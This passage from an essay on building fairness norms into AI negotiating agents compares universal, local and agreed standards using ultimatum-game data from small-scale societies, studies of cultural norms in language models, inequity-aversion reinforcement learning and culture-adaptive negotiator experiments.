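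The models' advice for Japan was less individualistic than Japanese people's own survey answers. The researchers conclude that the models were reproducing a traditional stereotype of Japan. A model that relies on the same stereotype when it bargains could misjudge what a Japanese partner considers fair, although giving advice about marriage or work is different from offering money.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with survey answers from many societies on norms about everyday behaviour, such as swearing or kissing. The researchers could also prompt the models in the local language for 16 of these societies. When people in one of the 16 rated a behaviour one point above the average for the group, the models' ratings for that society tended to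 be only 0.4 to 0.6 points above average.

Using local languages instead of English made the models' differences between societies larger, but not much more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most on size, closing 69% of the gap between its differences in English and the real ones. But the correlation between its differences and the real ones was only about 0.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation of the four models, at 0.43. The models therefore capture some of the variation in norms, but a model told only its partner's country could easily adjust its standard for a fair offer by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction.

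## Which standard of fairness to build into an agent

Suppose a trading company uses an agent to make deals in a town and a village. Each deal brings a gain of 100, and the agent offers the local partner a share. People usually offer each other 50 in the town and 26 in the village, which is the average offer among the Machiguenga.

The company could have the agent apply one standard everywhere, follow local norms, or use a standard that the parties can see, contest and agree on.

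| Standard | Offer in the town | Offer in the village | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard, here an equal split | 50 | 50 | The company, which gives up 24 more than village custom requires |
| The norm of the place | 50 | 26 | Villagers, who get 24 less than townspeople for the same deal |
| An agreed standard | Whatever they agree | Whatever they agree | Probably whoever has less to fall back on |

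### One standard everywhere

Moral universalists think some principles hold for everyone, whatever their society teaches. On this view, a villager and a townsperson who contribute equally to the same gain have an equal claim to it, even if the villager expects less.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want only what seems within reach. If so, their contentment is poor evidence that others treat them well. Several Machiguenga told Henrich they would accept any amount of money. This shows that they preferred some money to none, but it doesn't show that a small amount was all they were owed.

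A universal standard doesn't have to be an equal split. If the villager did two thirds of the work, a meritocrat would offer 67 in either place. Need might also matter. When de Jong and colleagues asked 160 students and staff in Maastricht how they would divide an imaginary €10, they offered about 45% to someone as well off as themselves, 65% to someone ten times poorer, and 30% to someone ten times richer.

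To allow for this, the researchers gave each person a priority and divided their payoff by it before applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula. If a poor villager's priority is four times the company's, a split of 20 for the company and 80 for the villager counts as equal, because 80/4 = 20. The designer still has to decide how much priority a poor person should get.

That decision is the main difficulty with a universal standard, because designers' views of fairness are also shaped by where they grew up. The 60-country study found wide disagreement about whether luck justifies inequality, so a company could easily mistake its own country's view for a universal one. Universalists can reply that a disputed question may still have a right answer, but the company would need a better reason for its answer than that it seems obvious to its own staff.

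### Building a dislike of inequality into the agent

Programmers have built a single standard of fairness into agents by subtracting a penalty for inequality from the reward the agents learn to maximise. De Jong and colleagues did this using the Fehr–Schmidt formula with α at 0.6. Their simulated agents divided 100 units and learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds. The table shows what two agents learned to do.

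| Proposer's β | Can the responder refuse? | Proposer keeps | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | No | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72 | 28 |

The same formula can therefore produce an agent that follows the town's custom, one that comes close to the village's, or one that takes everything. A company that says its agent dislikes inequality reveals very little about how the agent will behave unless it also gives the parameter values. Only a β above 0.5 gives any protection to partners who can't refuse.

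In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tried the same penalties in longer games, in which five agents collected apples. Because the agents earned rewards at different times, they compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less.

In one game, apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In a group of five agents that disliked being ahead of the others, two regularly did the cleaning. This solution worked only when the whole group shared the dislike, and Hughes and colleagues call these agents "quite exploitable".

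In the other game, apples stopped growing back if the agents picked too many in one area. A single agent that disliked being behind could save the orchard by fining the others. Each fine took 1 point from that agent and 50 from its target, so the group lost a great deal to fines. An agent that only dislikes being ahead will therefore share but can't protect itself, while one that dislikes being behind may protect the group but with large losses to its members.

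### The norm of the place

Moral relativists think that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some society. An offer of 26 would then be unfair by the town's standards and fair by the village's, and neither standard would be more correct than the other.

The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that relativism doesn't imply that outsiders should respect local norms, because "respect every society's norms" is itself a universal rule. The simplest kind of relativism also makes reformers wrong by definition. A few Machiguenga offered half and called it fair, and on this view they would be mistaken just because most of their neighbours disagreed.

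People can defend following local norms without being relativists. Customs let people plan, and a newcomer may not understand what a custom is for. A universalist can accept these reasons, just as someone who believes in road safety everywhere will drive on the left in England.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, argue that writing a universal moral code for AI is difficult or even impossible. They propose that an agent learn its community's values as a child does, by watching people. Their method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain what people do.

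In one study, 190 white and 110 Latino Americans played an online cooking game. Each player could make their own onion soup or spend time passing onions to a partner whose kitchen was less convenient. In the first round, Latino players passed 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and white players passed 0.14. Agents trained on each group's play learned to value sharing to different degrees.

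The evidence for two distinct norms is fairly weak. The groups differed significantly only in the first round, and gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Players also shared more after a partner had helped them, so the same person's behaviour changed during a short game.

An agent that learns from behaviour may learn what people put up with. Most of the Derung farmers who offered half to a household that had done less work thought another division was best. An agent that watched them would learn the custom, but it would have to ask them to learn about their doubts.

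Researchers are still working on this. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds preference-based learning to inverse reinforcement learning, using people's comparisons between options as well as their actions. Language models offer a shortcut because they are trained on a great deal of text about many societies, but the 2026 comparison with survey answers found that they captured local differences in everyday norms only roughly.

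### Copying the offer without copying the roles

Among villagers, an offer of 26 out of 100 may be fairer than it looks. The Machiguenga seemed to think it was just bad luck to be the responder. If chance decides who proposes in each deal, each villager gets 74 half the time and 26 the other half, which averages 50.

The company's agent always proposes, so it gets 74 every time. It has copied the villagers' usual offer but not the arrangement that made the offer tolerable. To follow the custom fully, it would have to let villagers propose half the time and accept 26 when they do. The company would then average 50, the same as with an equal split.

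This argument relies on what people said about a game that assigned roles by chance, while in real trade the same families may always make the offers. The argument still weakens the case for 26, because a company that wants to respect local custom shouldn't adopt only the half that benefits it.

### Negotiators that learn a country's habits

An agent can adapt to local habits without being told what those habits are. *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* (Gal, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) tested such an agent with 209 students in the United States and Lebanon. Each player needed coloured chips to move a piece across a board. Players earned 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip, and lost 10 for each square they finished short of the goal. They could agree to swap chips, but they didn't have to deliver what they had promised.

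The agent tracked how often its partner offered more chips than they asked for, and what share of the promised chips they sent. It kept its first promise in full. After that, it sent all the chips it had promised to reliable partners, none to unreliable ones, and often only some to those in between. It also made more generous offers to cooperative partners.

| | United States | Lebanon |
|---|---|---|
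| Share of promised benefit that people delivered | 65% | 92% |
| Share that the agent delivered | 62% | 98% |
| People's average score | 146 | 180 |
| Agent's average score | 170 | 159 |

The agent didn't know which country it was in, yet it behaved very differently in each. It beat the Americans with offers that favoured itself but that they still accepted. In Lebanon it sorted partners only into low, medium and high reliability, so it treated people who kept most of their promises as if they kept all of them, and some of them took advantage of that.

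The students' first offers gave the opposite impression. If both sides had kept their word, American offers would have left the agent with 138 points on average, and Lebanese offers with only 99. A designer who looked only at offers would have concluded that the Americans were more generous, without noticing how much they failed to deliver. The students received a flat fee whatever they scored, so they might have kept more or fewer promises if their pay had depended on their score.

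*A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation* (Haim, 2012) describes a successor that started with a model of each country and then adjusted to the individual. It learned from earlier games, including 222 against the agent built by Gal and colleagues. Against 157 new players, it averaged 193 points to their 76 in the United States, 133 to 95 in Lebanon, and 153 to 98 in Israel.

The goal was to outscore people in all three countries, but that doesn't guarantee good agreements. In Lebanon, the new agent and its partners averaged about 227 points combined, compared with 339 in the earlier study, and the agent's own score was lower too. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different mixes of games, but it suggests that an agent can beat its partners by leaving both sides worse off.

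These negotiators show that an agent can learn what people in a country will accept, but not that it will use this knowledge to treat them fairly. An agent that knows villagers accept 26 can use this to avoid offending them or to avoid paying more.

### A standard the parties can see, contest and agree on

A company might leave the choice between the town's standard and the village's to the people affected. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the one true morality for AI.

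In the village, the agent would tell its partner how large the gain is, how much it proposes to keep, and why. The partner could dispute the figures or suggest another rule. For example, a villager who learned that the gain was 100 might ask whether the company would accept 26 if their positions were reversed.

Impartiality is a strong test of a fairness rule. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call a rule impartial if its result stays the same when the parties trade places. An impartial rule that counts 74 for the company and 26 for the villager as fair must count the reverse as equally fair. To insist on 74 for itself, the company needs to point to a relevant difference, such as extra work or risk, and the villager's lower expectations are a weak reason.

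Agreement is also a flawed standard, because people with few alternatives will accept poor terms. Suppose the company can earn 40 elsewhere and the villager can earn nothing. Nash's bargaining rule gives each side its alternative plus half of what remains, so the company gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the villager gets 30. Both might sign, though the villager would get only 4 more than under the local custom. For agreement to show that a deal is fair, the villager needs another way to earn a living, or someone to bargain for the whole village.

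People may also disagree about rules even when they know all the facts. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one side favours Nash's rule and the other favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 sacks of grain, and the first could use all 100 but the second has room for only 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the first side 67 and the second 33. Either side could sincerely feel exploited by the other's proposal.

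### When people from both places meet

A rule to follow the local norm is ambiguous when a villager deals with a townsperson. The agent could use the norm of the place where they meet, the recipient's home, or the proposer's home. Suppose the villager and the townsperson make two deals worth 100 each, with each person proposing once.

| Rule | Villager's total | Townsperson's total |
|---|---|---|
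| Always offer 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Follow the custom of the meeting place | 100 | 100 |
| Follow the recipient's home custom | 76 | 124 |
| Follow the proposer's home custom | 124 | 76 |

Going by the recipient's custom favors the townsperson, although it may sound respectful. The villager gets 26 as a recipient and only 50 as a proposer, so the townsperson ends up with 48 more over two deals. The custom of the meeting place treats them equally, but only because they take turns proposing.

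Agents built separately for the two places could fail to reach any agreement. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

B gives the larger total, and S is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. Each of the three choices follows a reasonable principle. But if one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to help the worse-off player, the first agent will choose B, the second will choose S, and both will get nothing.

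Stastny and colleagues built agents that could follow several rules and that looked for one both sides allowed. These agents cooperated significantly more often. But a flexible agent is easier to exploit, because if the second player accepts either rule, the first can insist on B and get 4 instead of 2. If the second player never gives way, it will sometimes get nothing from a partner who honestly disagrees. The safe Pareto improvements described earlier can make such failures less harmful, but they don't determine which rule is fair.

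### Reputation between groups

When people from both places trade in one market, how they treat each other also depends on what gives them a good reputation. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) models a population in which 90% belong to one group and 10% to another. People meet in pairs, and one person can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 5. Everyone then learns whether the first person now counts as good or bad.

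The judgement of a donor can depend on whether the donor helped, whether the recipient had a good reputation, and whether the two belong to the same group. This makes eight possible situations. A norm sets a good or bad judgement for each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible norms. Smit and Santos combined each norm with every strategy the two groups could follow, and checked which of the 65,536 combinations were stable. They measured fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's.

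If the majority never helped anyone, the minority couldn't sustain cooperation even among themselves. But some norms that judged people differently by group led to a stable outcome in which the majority helped only each other and the minority helped nobody. Cooperation looks high in such a population because most encounters are between members of the majority, but the minority gets no help.

Norms that ignored group membership made the outcome fair, though sometimes only because nobody cooperated. The norms that did best on both fairness and cooperation used either stern judging or simple standing within groups, and either of the two between groups. Under stern judging, people earn a good reputation by helping those who have one and refusing to help those who don't, and lose it by doing the opposite. Under simple standing, they lose it only by refusing to help someone with a good reputation.

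Smit and Santos then simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents that learned from experience. Several norms that had looked good in theory led to less cooperation or less fairness, while stern judging lost very little. When helping was less beneficial, stern judging worked reliably only if enough agents already helped those with good reputations.

The model assumes that everyone sees the same reputations, and it imposes the norm from outside, so it doesn't show how a town and a village would come to share one. But it does show that a market can need a common rule even if people's offers differ. Bias is also a real risk. In one experiment that Smit and Santos cite, Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

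### Does offering less keep people poor?

The strongest objection to offering villagers 26 is that it prolongs their disadvantage. Over 1,000 deals, they would receive 26,000 instead of 50,000. They would have less to save and weaker alternatives the next time they bargain, and their acceptance would then be taken as evidence that 26 is the right offer.

A learning agent can make this worse, because its own offers become part of the local custom. Suppose it becomes the village's main buyer and each year offers 10% less than the previous year's average. If villagers keep accepting and its offers set the new average, the usual offer falls from 26 to about 15 in five years. No villager would have chosen this decline, but an agent that looked up the local norm would find nothing wrong with the lower offers.

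Defenders of local norms reply that a foreign standard can be an imposition too. If outsiders start paying 50 without giving the village a say, villagers may quarrel with neighbours who still offer 26. A generous offer can also be a burden where large gifts create debts, as among the Au and Gnau.

The reply is a good argument against surprising people with generosity, but a weaker argument for paying them less. The generous offers that the Au and Gnau refused were above half, and nothing suggests that the Machiguenga would have refused an even split. The company can also explain that the 50 is payment for a share in the deal and that the partner owes nothing in return. It could let partners take less if they prefer, or pay part of the money into a village fund like the Orma's *harambee*.

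A partner who is offered too much can often turn down the excess, if the agent allows it, but one who is offered too little can only accept or lose the deal. So when the designer doesn't know which mistake the agent is making, it is safer to start from an equal split and let the partner ask for something else. The split should apply to what is left after real extra costs. If reaching the village costs the company 30 and this hasn't yet been subtracted from the 100, only 70 is left to divide, or 35 each.

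### What the designer has to find out first

The designer first needs to know who the parties are and what roles they play. If the agent represents a company that makes every offer, copying a custom from people who take turns making offers will favour the company. The designer also needs to know who receives the money, since a partner may be bargaining for a whole household.

The designer also needs to know whether the other side can refuse. Being able to refuse gives a partner some protection against a badly chosen standard, but little if the agent is the only buyer, so the designer should also ask what happens to people who refuse.

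An agent can learn more about a partner it will deal with again. The agent in the American and Lebanese study needed at least one exchange before it could judge its partner's reliability. In a single deal, an agent has only its starting assumptions, but in a long relationship it can begin with a modest risk, adjust to how its partner behaves, and correct a division that turns out to have been unfair.

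Finally, the designer should find out how much individuals differ from the local average, since a person's society explained only about an eighth of the variation in offers across the fifteen small-scale societies. If 31% of villagers offered 50 and the rest offered 15, the average would be about 26, but an agent that offered everyone 26 would be following a norm that no one in the village holds.
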